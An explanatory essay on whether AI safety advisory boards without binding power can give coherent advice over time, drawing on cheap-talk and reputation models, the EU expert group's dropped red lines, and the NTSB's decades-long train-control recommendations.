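# Can AI safety boards that only advise keep a coherent policy?

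## What advisory boards are and what a coherent policy would mean

An AI advisory board is a standing group that examines the risks of AI systems and recommends what a company, government or international body should do about them. The recipient may reject the recommendations. AI companies, governments, the European Union and the United Nations have set up such boards since about 2018. The members tend to be academics, engineers, lawyers and former officials, and most serve part-time.

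People with no power to stop AI companies do much of the work of reviewing AI risk. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests new models by agreement with the companies that make them. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), points out that the institute "is not a regulator". Because companies cooperate voluntarily, the institute has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department, is weaker still. According to the Associated Press report *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Both bodies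 exist mainly to run tests, so neither is strictly an advisory board, but like an advisory board, they can advise companies without being able to give them orders.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Most of these policies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

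Six companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House have agreed to aim for an independent committee of each company's board to meet by 31 January 2027 and review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In California, a group of experts convened by the governor has recommended that the state be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The experts can't order a shutdown, and no one is required to give the state that power because they recommended it.

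The usual complaint about advisory boards is that nobody listens to them, but a more basic question is whether their advice is consistent. If a board recommends caution in March and haste in September without explaining why, even a company that followed its advice faithfully would have no coherent policy. Can a board that only advises stay consistent over the years, or does it slip into one-off decisions that no stated principle connects?

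### Hosts, remits and binding decisions

The *host* is the company, agency or government that sets up the board and receives its advice. The *remit* is the written statement of the questions that the board may or must consider. Small differences in a remit can matter a lot, such as whether the board can choose its own subjects. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, can take up a subject on its own initiative (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*). The EU's Advisory Forum on AI, by contrast, writes its opinions at the request of the officials it advises (European Commission, *AI Advisory Forum*). If a board may speak only when the host asks, the host picks the cases, and the board may never get two similar ones in a row.

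A *binding decision* is one that the host has promised, or is legally required, to carry out. A board can make binding decisions on some matters and only advise on others. For example, Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts but only recommends changes to Meta's policies.

The word "standing" in the definition also excludes groups like California's, which met to advise on a single report. Such a group can contradict itself within the report, but it doesn't last long enough to change its position from one year to the next.

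### From consultation to veto

Boards differ in how much power they have over a host that disagrees with them. The weakest form is informal consultation, in which the host asks people for their views but has no obligation to them, not even to record that it asked. OpenAI's council on well-being is close to this. The company plans regular check-ins and recurring meetings with the members, and writes in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

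A board gives formal advice when it adopts a recommendation as a body and delivers it to the host, which may accept, reject or ignore it. Under a *duty to respond*, the host may still reject the recommendation, but it must answer in public, usually within a set time, and give reasons for any rejection.

A board with the power to delay can hold up a release until the host has met some condition. An advisory body can gain this power quickly. When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its own directors, it was asked to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By September 2024, the committee and the full board had the authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed", according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

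A veto is stronger on paper than a power to delay because it ends the matter, but a delay that lasts until the people who imposed it are satisfied is nearly equivalent. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes a power of this kind, which lets the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, halt the release of a model. The statement comes from critics who hold that the restructuring still conflicts with OpenAI's charitable mission, so they had little reason to describe the arrangement favorably.

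The table places eight bodies on this range. The six below the power to delay are advisory boards as defined here, and the other two are included for comparison.

| Step | Body | Host | Year | Who decides in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal consultation | Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | 2025 | OpenAI |
| Formal advice | Advisory body on AI | UN Secretary-General | 2023 | Member states |
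| Formal advice | Expert Advisory Panel | International AI Safety Report | 2024 | The report's chair |
| Formal advice | Advisory Forum | European Commission and the EU's AI Board | 2026 | The Commission and the AI Board |
| Formal advice | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | 2023 | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the directors may reverse |
| Duty to respond | Oversight Board | Meta | 2020 | Meta on its policies; the board on single posts |
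| Power to delay | Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's directors, now those of the OpenAI Foundation | 2024 | The committee together with the full board |
| Veto | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group, the operating company | 2025 | The Foundation's directors |

The UN body, which the Secretary-General convened in October 2023, fits the definition loosely because it has delivered what Asia Times calls its final report. The year listed for the Advisory Forum is when its members were appointed, on 1 June 2026, according to *The Advisory Forum* (2026) on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Expert Advisory Panel has nominees from 30 countries and from international organisations. It advises one person, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on what his report should contain, under written principles that allow the report to note dissent, according to the UK government's notice *International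 AI Safety Report* (2024). The entry for the Safety Advisory Group follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

A board's power also depends on how secure the board is. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the models they use internally, recommends that companies consider external oversight boards but warns that a board's value depends on who can disband or overrule it. A veto is weaker, and closer to advice, if the host can dismiss the board's members at short notice.

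### Three tests of coherence

An advisory board has a *coherent policy* if its advice treats like cases alike and follows from principles the board has stated, and if the board explains any changes in that advice. A hypothetical board will illustrate how advice can pass or fail each of these three tests.

Suppose a language model company appoints a board of seven outside experts, who publish a single principle, on biological weapons. Before each release, the company gives untrained volunteers a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work of growing a pathogen and counts how many of the steps they complete with the model's help. If they complete more than a fifth, the board will recommend that only vetted customers get the model until outside testers have tried for thirty days to defeat its safeguards and failed. The board then reviews three models, in March, September and the following April.

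In March the volunteers complete 30 per cent of the steps, and the board recommends vetted access and a thirty-day wait. The board passes because this advice follows from its stated principle. Suppose the members also advise the company to keep the model out of schools. That may be excellent advice, but none of their published principles mentions children. If they neither write one that does nor say that they would advise the same next time, they have made an *ad hoc decision*, which is a decision on one case that neither applies a principle nor creates one for the next case.

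Passing this test means little when the principle is vague. A board that promised to oppose "unacceptable" risk could reconcile that promise with any recommendation. Company policies already have this problem. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition behind them. A board that adopts the terms of the company it advises will have equally vague principles.

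The September model scores 31 per cent and has the same safeguards as the March one. A board that treats like cases alike gives the same advice, and may cite March as a *precedent*, an earlier decision that it treats as a reason for deciding a similar case the same way. The board fails if it clears the September model for general release and its published reasons identify no difference between the two. A member might object that a rival had released a comparable model the week before, so holding this one back would protect nobody. That may be true, but whether two cases are alike depends on which features count under the board's principles, and the published principle doesn't mention rivals. The members can amend it, but they then have to apply the amendment to later models. If they consider the rival's release in this case and ignore rivals in later ones, they are only using it as an excuse.

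In April the score is 28 per cent, and the board asks for a wait of only ten days. It passes if it explains in a published note that testers found every serious weakness within the first week of both earlier rounds, so ten days is enough for this model and later ones. It fails if it gives the new figure without explanation. The failure would have been harder to spot if the board had asked for thirty days in March, twenty-one in September and ten in April, with each figure close enough to the last that nobody remarked on it. This is *drift*, a gradual change in a board's recommendations that it neither announces nor explains. Stelling and colleagues met the same difficulty when companies revised their own safety policies. Some commitments had grown weaker, and without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat.

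The example shows two limits of the tests. First, they depend on a published record. A board that publishes nothing may be perfectly coherent, but outsiders cannot know whether it is. Second, coherent advice can still be bad. A board whose only published principle was that the company knows best would pass the tests by recommending every release, because it would treat every case alike and never have a change to explain.

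### Coherence and influence

*Influence* is how much the board's advice changes the host's conduct. It is separate from coherence, and the invented board can have both, either one alone, or neither.

| | The company follows the advice | The company ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The board is consistent** | The board asks for thirty days each time, and the company waits | The board asks for thirty days each time, and the company releases at once |
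| **The board is erratic** | The board asks for thirty days, then none, then sixty, without reasons, and the company obeys each time | The board asks for thirty days, then none, then sixty, and the company goes its own way |

Whether a company follows a board's recommendations doesn't show whether the board has a coherent policy. When a company overrides a consistent recommendation, the refusal is evidence about the company rather than the board. A company can also follow three contradictory recommendations exactly and end up acting inconsistently. Compliance is a poor measure of the board's influence too, since a company that waits thirty days on the board's advice may have planned to wait that long anyway.

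OpenAI says that it consulted individual members of what became its well-being council while designing parental controls, and that their feedback shaped the tone of the messages it sends to parents and teenagers. If that is right, people on the lowest step of the range had some influence, but this doesn't show whether they would give the same advice next time. A temporary commission that OpenAI convened on its nonprofit structure advised that a nonprofit should keep control of the company. The recommendations did not bind OpenAI, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* observes that they offer a framework by which people may judge the company later. Advice still serves this purpose when the host rejects it, but only if the advice is consistent. If it is erratic, almost anything the host does will agree with some part of it.

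### Three views

Influence and coherence may still be related in practice. A board that expects its advice to be refused may start to soften it, or may work out its reasons more carefully, and people disagree about which is more likely.

Some people argue that boards without authority drift towards whatever advice the host will accept, because nothing happens when their advice changes. Others argue that such boards have to persuade, and that the reasons they publish tie them to their earlier advice. A third group argues that advisory boards shouldn't be held to a coherent policy at all, because AI changes so quickly that a principle written for one model will mislead about the next. They think advisers should judge each case on its facts.

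Those who expect drift and those who trust in published reasons disagree about whether experts are kept consistent by responsibility for the consequences or by the embarrassment of contradicting themselves in print. This is at least partly a question of fact. If bodies with binding power are no steadier than bodies without it, lack of authority is a poor explanation of drift. Defenders of case-by-case judgment disagree with both camps about whether successive AI models are similar enough for last year's reasons to apply. That is harder to settle from the record, because someone first has to decide which cases were alike.

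## The case that boards without authority drift

People who expect advisory boards to drift argue that even honest and able advisers would do so because of the position they are in. The host chooses the questions and can ignore any answer it dislikes, so members learn to adjust their advice to what it will accept. Nobody can appeal, so the board faces no consequences for being inconsistent, and members who keep losing arguments have little reason to stay. The argument works only if at least one of these pressures makes a board's advice incoherent and not merely weak.

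### The host chooses the questions

The invented board has a thirty-day wait for risky models. Suppose the company shows it the March model, skips review of the September model by calling it a "minor update", and returns the following April to ask only how to word a warning to customers. The board has now dealt with two matters that have almost nothing in common, and the company has released a model that the board would have delayed. The board has lost influence without contradicting itself, because it never got the chance to apply its March decision to a second model.

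A company can do more damage by changing the question it asks the board. Suppose that in March it asks whether a model is fit for release, and in September it asks which of three safeguards to add before a release on Tuesday. Members who answer only the September question will appear to approve a release that their own principle rules out. They can avoid this by also saying whether the model should be released. For example, they could recommend the second safeguard but advise the company to still hold the model for thirty days. Unless the board's remit forbids such additions, the company's control of the agenda leaves gaps in its advice, but makes the advice incoherent only if members let the company's wording decide their answer.

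### Advice that carries no commitment

If a board knows the company may ignore its advice, it has a reason to give the advice most likely to move the company, which may not be the advice it thinks best. Economists study this problem with models of *cheap talk*, in which the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the message binds nobody. Crawford and Sobel built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A well-informed adviser sends a message to a decision-maker, who then does whatever seems best given that message. The two want somewhat different things, and both know this.

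To apply it to the invented board, let the danger of a new AI system be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The board knows the number and the company doesn't. The company wants precautions that match the danger, so a system at 0.5 would get precautions of 0.5. The board is more cautious and wants them higher by an amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the precautions it wants and those the company takes.

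Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the board reports exact figures. If the company believed them, the board could get the decision it wanted by exaggerating, reporting 0.6 for a system at 0.5. The company would expect this and subtract 0.1, the board would add more to compensate, and the company could no longer learn anything from the figures.

Vague reports are more credible than precise ones. If the board says only "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, the company takes precautions of 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. At a danger of exactly 0.3 the board would like precautions of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It prefers the company to hear "low" for any safer system and "high" for any more dangerous one. The company has no reason to disbelieve the board, because the board has no reason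 to lie.

The same reasoning applies to longer scales. At each boundary the board must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the shortest has length *x*, the lengths add up to *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *x* must be greater than zero, the board can use *N* distinct messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

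| Gap between board and company (*b*) | Most messages possible | Where the scale divides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nowhere, so the company learns nothing |

Advice therefore becomes less detailed as the two sides' aims diverge. Crawford and Sobel also proved that the decision-maker does better the closer the two sides' preferences are, provided they settle on the most detailed scale available. Their proof that such scales exist contained some incorrect statements, but the theorem still holds. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the statements in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

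In the example, the intervals lengthen as the danger rises, so a cautious board is least precise about the most dangerous systems. Even with a gap of only 0.02, it sends the same message for every danger level above 0.64, where the company most needs to tell a bad system from a disastrous one.

This is still a coherent policy. A board that calls every danger below 0.3 "low" treats like cases alike, and it could state the scale openly in its report. It doesn't soften its advice either, since the company knows how to interpret the words and on average does so correctly.

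The model supports the drift argument more strongly if the gap between the company and the board changes. Suppose a rival's success makes the company more impatient, and the gap widens from 0.02 to 0.1. For a system with a danger of 0.2, the board would have sent the middle one of five messages before, but now it sends "low", even though the system is just as dangerous. If the board's published principles don't mention the company's impatience, the board has treated like cases differently. Its members may not notice, because they have only adapted to what the company would believe.

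Giving the adviser the decision would not always help. Deimen and Szalay (2017) modelled an expert who chooses what to investigate. If the decision-maker hands over the decision, the expert studies whatever bears on his own preferred outcome. An expert who can only advise has to persuade the decision-maker, who he knows will discount one-sided findings. In some settings, he therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and advice works better than delegation.

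### Advisers who protect their reputations

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser and decision-maker want different things. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) showed that advice can fail even when they want the same thing, if the decision-maker isn't sure that they do. His example is a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is bad policy but fears that if she says so, the policy maker will think she is racist and discount her advice on everything else.

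An AI company might similarly suspect that some safety experts want to stop every release, whatever the evidence. Suppose it thinks one expert is equally likely to be fair-minded or an alarmist who always warns of danger. Dangerous and safe systems are equally common, and an expert's evidence is right three times in four. This expert is in fact fair-minded, and she finds signs of danger and reports them.

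By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the company's confidence that she is fair-minded falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent if her warning proves wrong. It also falls, to 43 per cent, if the warning proves right, because alarmists give correct warnings more often than fair-minded advisers do. If she calls the system safe, the company's confidence rises to 100 per cent, because an alarmist would never say that.

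Even an adviser who isn't vain may want to avoid looking like an alarmist, because a company that thinks she is one will discount her next warning, which may matter more. She therefore has a reason to call a dangerous system safe now in order to be believed later. Morris proved that if the later decision is important enough to her, the company can learn nothing from her advice, because even fair-minded experts will say "safe" regardless of what they find.

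However, with the figures above, Morris's formulas imply that the expert can keep reporting honestly unless the next decision matters to her about twelve times as much as the present one. That is unlikely if she believes the system in front of her could cause a catastrophe. It might be true if she expects to review many more systems and thinks this one carries a modest risk. Morris found no general rule for longer relationships, in which a patient adviser has more to gain from a good reputation but also more time to earn one honestly.

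This can make advice incoherent as well as weak. An adviser who always says "safe" is useless but consistent. In some outcomes of Morris's model, however, the honest adviser sometimes tells the truth about a danger and sometimes lies about it, given the same evidence. Whether she can risk being honest also depends on how much the decision-maker already trusts her, which a board would not include in its principles. She can't explain the inconsistency in public without destroying the reputation she was protecting. Her advice would fail all three tests of coherence, so this is a much better argument for drift than the one from coarse messages.

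The argument has limits, most of which Morris sets out himself. It applies only to soft evidence, such as an expert's overall impression. If she can prove afterwards what she saw, concern for her reputation encourages honesty instead, so a board that counts completed laboratory steps has a protection that a board relying on its members' general judgment lacks. The argument also assumes that everyone knows which way a biased adviser would lean. If the company thinks an expert might be biased in either direction, honest reporting can survive when there are only two possible messages, but on a finer scale the reports cluster in the middle. Suspicion may also do some good by leading real alarmists to warn less often.

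Chen and Ishida, replying to Morris, found that experts who worry about their long-term reputation may also give deliberately unwelcome advice, so blunt advice isn't necessarily honest. A board with this worry might sound tougher than its evidence warrants, which is just as hard to reconcile with a stated principle.

### The red lines of the EU's expert group

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in June 2018, is a well-documented case of an AI advisory group accused of softening its advice. The Commission asked its 52 members for two documents, one setting out ethics guidelines and the other recommending policy and investment. The group was not quite a standing board because it had a fixed list of tasks, but it published enough for outsiders to compare its positions over time.

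Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should pursue in Europe. They held workshops and drew up a list. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, it included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

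A leaked early draft of the guidelines listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The version published in December 2018 used the phrase "critical concerns" instead, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. In the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the members admitted that they had not agreed on how far these uses raised concerns and warned that they might later shorten the list. Klöver and Fanta report that "red lines" and "non-negotiable" were both gone by the final version of April 2019.

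Metzinger (2019) had complained about this a few weeks earlier in slides for a European Parliament seminar. He listed the group's members as 23 people from companies, 19 from academia and ten from civil society, including only four philosophers, and described the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated". He also defined *ethics washing* as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In his op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called the guidelines themselves an example of it, but also the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final text, shared his disappointment.

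Others who sat in the meetings support part of this. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology trade association, had got the term "red lines" removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. The digital-rights organisation Access Now, which also had a member in the group, argued in *Algorithmic accountability* that the imbalance had given industry's concerns too much weight. These accounts come from people who lost the argument. They may still be accurate, but they can't establish why the other members voted or drafted as they did.

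The group also had other reasons to revise. The public consultation on the December draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's notice *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The claim that nothing non-negotiable remained is also too strong. The summary *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (greentfrapp, 2019) notes that the final text still described some fundamental rights as absolute and not subject to balancing, with human dignity as the example. That is much vaguer than a ban on scoring citizens, because a developer can respect dignity in general while disputing whether a particular product violates it.

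Hasselbalch, another member, replied in *A human centric approach to AI* that the group had balanced the different interests and that the outcome was "actually a success". She agreed that mass scoring and autonomous weapons were very serious matters, but thought they needed law rather than an ethics guideline. She expected the group to return to its critical concerns in the policy recommendations.

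In a June 2019 report, the group called for a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. ALLAI, whose founders had worked on the report, lists this recommendation first in the selection in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Access Now welcomed the proposed ban and a call for specific criteria for red lines, but thought the report overall put too much emphasis on getting AI into use quickly.

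On this record, the group looks weak in April but not obviously incoherent. The red lines in the leaked draft were never the group's advice, so dropping them made its published position milder without contradicting an earlier one. Its position on scoring grew firmer between April and June, whereas a board drifting towards whatever is acceptable should grow milder. If Hasselbalch is right that guidelines and proposals for law do different jobs, the two documents are consistent. Metzinger could reply that whoever wrote the leaked draft plainly thought red lines belonged in the guidelines, and that the distinction between the two jobs was a convenient justification found later.

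Klöver and Fanta also report that the pressure to drop the red lines came from other members, not from the Commission. This fits the theory that boards try to please their hosts only if the Commission's choice of members counts as pressure. That is different from claiming that advisers soften their positions because they lack power, since a committee with the same members and a binding vote might have deleted the same words.

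The Commission did disappoint the group later. After it published a white paper on AI in February 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. This was a failure of influence that came after the experts had given their advice.

### Inconsistency without a penalty

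A company that loses in court can often appeal, and its lawyers will search earlier judgments for a similar case that went the other way. Judges know this when they write their rulings. Nobody has the same motive to search an advisory board's past recommendations. A company that dislikes a recommendation can ignore it, which is easier than contesting it, and the people who would suffer from a bad release usually have nowhere to complain. If a board asks for thirty days in one case and ten in the next, it may be nobody's job to compare the two.

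The lack of consequences for contradicting itself explains a board's incoherence better than the host's control of the agenda does, but only partly, because the board still needs some reason to contradict itself. Fatigue, new members, or the worries about reputation that Morris describes could provide one. Without such a reason, members may keep applying their principles out of professional pride.

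Lack of appeal is also different from lack of authority. A committee that has a veto but nobody above it can contradict itself with as little consequence as a board that only advises. If decisions stay consistent because they can be appealed, then giving a board binding power won't prevent drift unless someone else can review how it uses that power.

An advisory board that drifts usually faces some consequences, though they are small. Freshfields compared the leaked and published versions of the EU draft during the public consultation, and Klöver and Fanta interviewed members about what had been removed, though nobody had appointed them to check. They had an earlier text to compare only because somebody leaked it, so this kind of check works badly on boards that keep both their drafts and their final advice private.

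### Members who leave

Resignations can change a board's advice even if no member changes their mind. Suppose that, on the same evidence, the seven members of the invented board would ask for waits of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days, and the board recommends the middle figure, 30. The two most cautious members tire of losing and resign. If the company doesn't replace them, the middle figure falls to 20. If the members who want 30 and 40 days then leave as well, it falls to 10. This is drift by the strict definition, but the remaining members may see nothing to explain, because their own views haven't changed.

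The host can speed this up by choosing replacements who agree with the members who stayed. But the remaining members can keep it from being drift by announcing that the board now favours a shorter wait and explaining why. A public resignation also makes the change harder to hide. When most of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned in 2022, it was obvious that the board had changed. The change is much easier to hide when members leave without comment at the end of their terms. Once the dissenters have gone, a board may become more consistent, because its position no longer depends on which faction turned up to the meeting.

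In the EU group, the threat of leaving had more effect than any departure. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including AI systems that might become conscious or escape human control. The December draft already described it as "highly controversial". Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, both academics rather than industry representatives, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The section was cut, and a footnote recorded that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. An advisory group depends on its members' reputations, so a respected member who is willing to leave has something close to a veto. Metzinger, who lost on both the red lines and the long-term risks, stayed until the guidelines were finished and took his objections to a newspaper.

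## The case that giving reasons keeps an advisory board consistent

Some people think a board that can't give orders is more careful about contradicting itself than a body with power, because it has to persuade. An adviser has more to lose from inconsistency because a company can ignore advice that makes no sense, whereas it must obey a regulator even if the regulator's decisions conflict. Advisers also have no budget to balance or product to ship, so they can recommend what their principles imply and leave the compromises to the company.

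### What a contradiction costs

Suppose the company doesn't know whether the invented board applies its published principle or decides at random, and thinks the two equally likely. Even a principled board slips occasionally, so assume its advice fits the principle 19 times in 20, while a random board's advice fits half the time. After three recommendations that fit, the company should, by Bayes' rule, be 87 per cent confident that the board is principled. After one that doesn't fit, its confidence should fall to 41 per cent, and the board then needs four more that fit to restore it. Since the board reviews a model about every six months, recovering from a single unexplained lapse would take two years. A regulator might lose just as much respect after a lapse, but the company would still have to wait the thirty days.

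The board gives up much less by explaining a change. If it publishes its reason for asking for ten days in April instead of thirty, the company can check whether the same reason applies to the next recommendation, and needn't treat the change as a lapse.

The adviser in Morris's model lies to protect her reputation, but she fears looking biased rather than arbitrary, and nobody else can see her evidence. Reputation is more likely to keep a board consistent when outsiders can check its advice against both its stated principle and the evidence.

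Boards can also protect their reputations in less useful ways. They can publish principles so vague that no advice could contradict them. Or they can keep defending a thirty-day wait after testers have shown that ten days is enough, because shortening it looks like admitting a mistake.

The claim about compromise has a similar weakness. If the company needs revenue from the September model by the end of the quarter, its managers will look for a delay somewhere between zero and thirty days, while the board can ask for thirty again. If the company then waits ten days, it is the company that has compromised, and the board's principle is intact for April. But a board that always ignores practical limits may persuade nobody, so its members' concern for their reputation also gives them a reason to compromise.

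### Compromise behind closed doors

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, examined the work of scientists who advised the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration. She argued that many of the questions put to them, such as how much evidence justifies restricting a chemical, have no purely scientific answer. Advisers settled these questions by negotiating with officials and with one another, and then tended to describe the result as science. Jasanoff didn't consider this dishonest, and she thought committees were most useful when they could work towards a "serviceable truth", an account sound enough to support a decision that can't wait for certainty.

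If she is right, advisers do compromise, but in private, before they publish. This can make their advice inconsistent because the line between science and policy can move. A board might treat the reliability of a laboratory test as a technical question in March and a matter of judgment in September, and give opposite advice while claiming both times to report only the facts.

In *Science on Stage* (2000), the sociologist of science Stephen Hilgartner showed that experts can stage their agreement. He analysed three reports on diet by committees of the US National Academy of Sciences as if they were theatrical performances. The committees argued in private, kept their drafts confidential and presented a united position to the public. The Academy withheld one of the three reports after its authors and reviewers failed to agree.

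Published reasons are less likely to bind a board when agreement is staged, meaning that members agree on the wording but don't share a principle. Without a shared principle to apply to the next case, they have to negotiate again and may reach a different position. Readers of the final text can't tell whether agreement was staged unless somebody leaks a draft, as happened with the EU expert group.

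### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has spent almost sixty years publishing recommendations it can't enforce, so it is a good test of the argument. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because investigators might need to find fault with the department's own work. The Board can make binding decisions only on appeals by pilots and others against penalties from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On safety, in the words of the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, "We can only make recommendations".

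A recommendation begins when investigators find a hazard. The Board approves a specific remedy and addresses it to whoever is best placed to carry it out, such as a regulator, manufacturer or trade association. It needn't wait for the final report, and can mark a recommendation as urgent if another accident might be imminent. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The Board issued urgent recommendations on helicopter routes in March, more than ten months before it finished the investigation.

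Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to an NTSB recommendation within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The reply must include a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses, and the NTSB must publish the reply alongside the recommendation. The department gives its own agencies only 30 days to answer urgent recommendations (DOT, 2026). This duty doesn't cover private companies or state governments. The NTSB asks them to meet the same deadlines, but they don't have to reply.

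The Board then grades the reply, and continues to track the recommendation until its members vote to close it. These are the main grades, from a 2008 version of the NTSB's *Status Definitions*:

| Grade | When the Board gives it |
|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the Board asked |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the Board wants it to think again |
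| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the Board asked |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refuses, and the Board expects nothing from further argument |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient rejects the recommendation for reasons that the Board accepts |
| Closed, superseded | The Board has issued a better recommendation on the same subject |

These rules help the Board pass the tests of coherence. If a recipient persuades the Board that a remedy wouldn't work, the Board records its change of mind by grading the recommendation "reconsidered". The Board also treats its old recommendations as reasons, much as Meta's Oversight Board cites its own precedents. In its 2025 report on the Boeing 737 that lost a door plug in flight, the Board made 19 new recommendations and repeated five earlier ones.

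Some evidence also suggests that the Board leaves compromise to others. In 2008 it said that it did not formally study the costs or benefits of its recommendations. It made 50 recommendations after the Washington collision, and Homendy (2026) insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that all of them had to be implemented. An agency that had to pay for the changes would probably have ranked them.

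### Fifty years of automatic train control

The Board's longest campaign was for *positive train control*, a system that automatically slows or stops a train to prevent collisions, derailments from excessive speed and movements through wrongly set switches. The Board traces the campaign to the night of 20 August 1969, when two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut. Four people died and 43 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019).

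The NTSB adopted its report, *Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970), in October of that year. Its recommendation, which Railway Age dates to 23 October, was modest. The Board asked the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, to study whether it could require some form of automatic control where passenger trains have to meet other trains. The request applied only if Congress gave the regulator more authority under a pending bill.

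Congress passed the Federal Railroad Safety Act that year. In 1971 the NTSB pointed out that the regulator now had the authority it needed, and recommended a programme that would require continuous automatic speed control on every passenger train. The advice had become much stronger in about a year, but it was consistent with the first request, which the Board had tied to the regulator's lack of authority.

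The regulator commissioned research in response to the 1970 recommendation, and concluded that the best system would cost too much and need too much installation to be possible at the time. The Board closed the recommendation as "acceptable action". In *PTC's 50th Anniversary?*, Schanoes, a retired railway manager, finds this a feeble response from a supposed pioneer, and notes that the railway put signals and automatic speed control on the line anyway. But the grade was correct by the Board's own definitions, since the Board had asked for a study and received one. His criticism shows that the first recommendation was weak, but not that the Board contradicted itself.

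The regulator still hadn't required the technology in 1987. After a passenger train ran into the back of a Conrail locomotive that had no device to stop it automatically, the NTSB referred in its letter to an earlier recommendation on the same problem. In another letter that year, the NTSB complained that for over ten years it had expected the regulator to require devices that keep trains apart. In 1990 it put train control on its first Most Wanted List, a public list of the improvements it considers most important.

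Congress required railways to install the train control system only after another disaster, a 2008 collision at Chatsworth, California, which the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* credits with prompting the law. The law set a deadline of the end of 2015, which Congress later extended to 2018. Progressive Railroading reported that some railways that met further conditions had until the end of 2020. After the railways met that last deadline, NTSB (2021) announced that it would close three of its main recommendations on train control. It counted 154 accidents it had investigated since 1969 that the technology could have prevented.

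This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that powerless advisers drift towards what the host will accept. For decades the regulator made clear that it didn't want to require automatic control, yet the Board's requests became firmer. The Board had little influence for most of that time, and Congress might have acted after Chatsworth without it.

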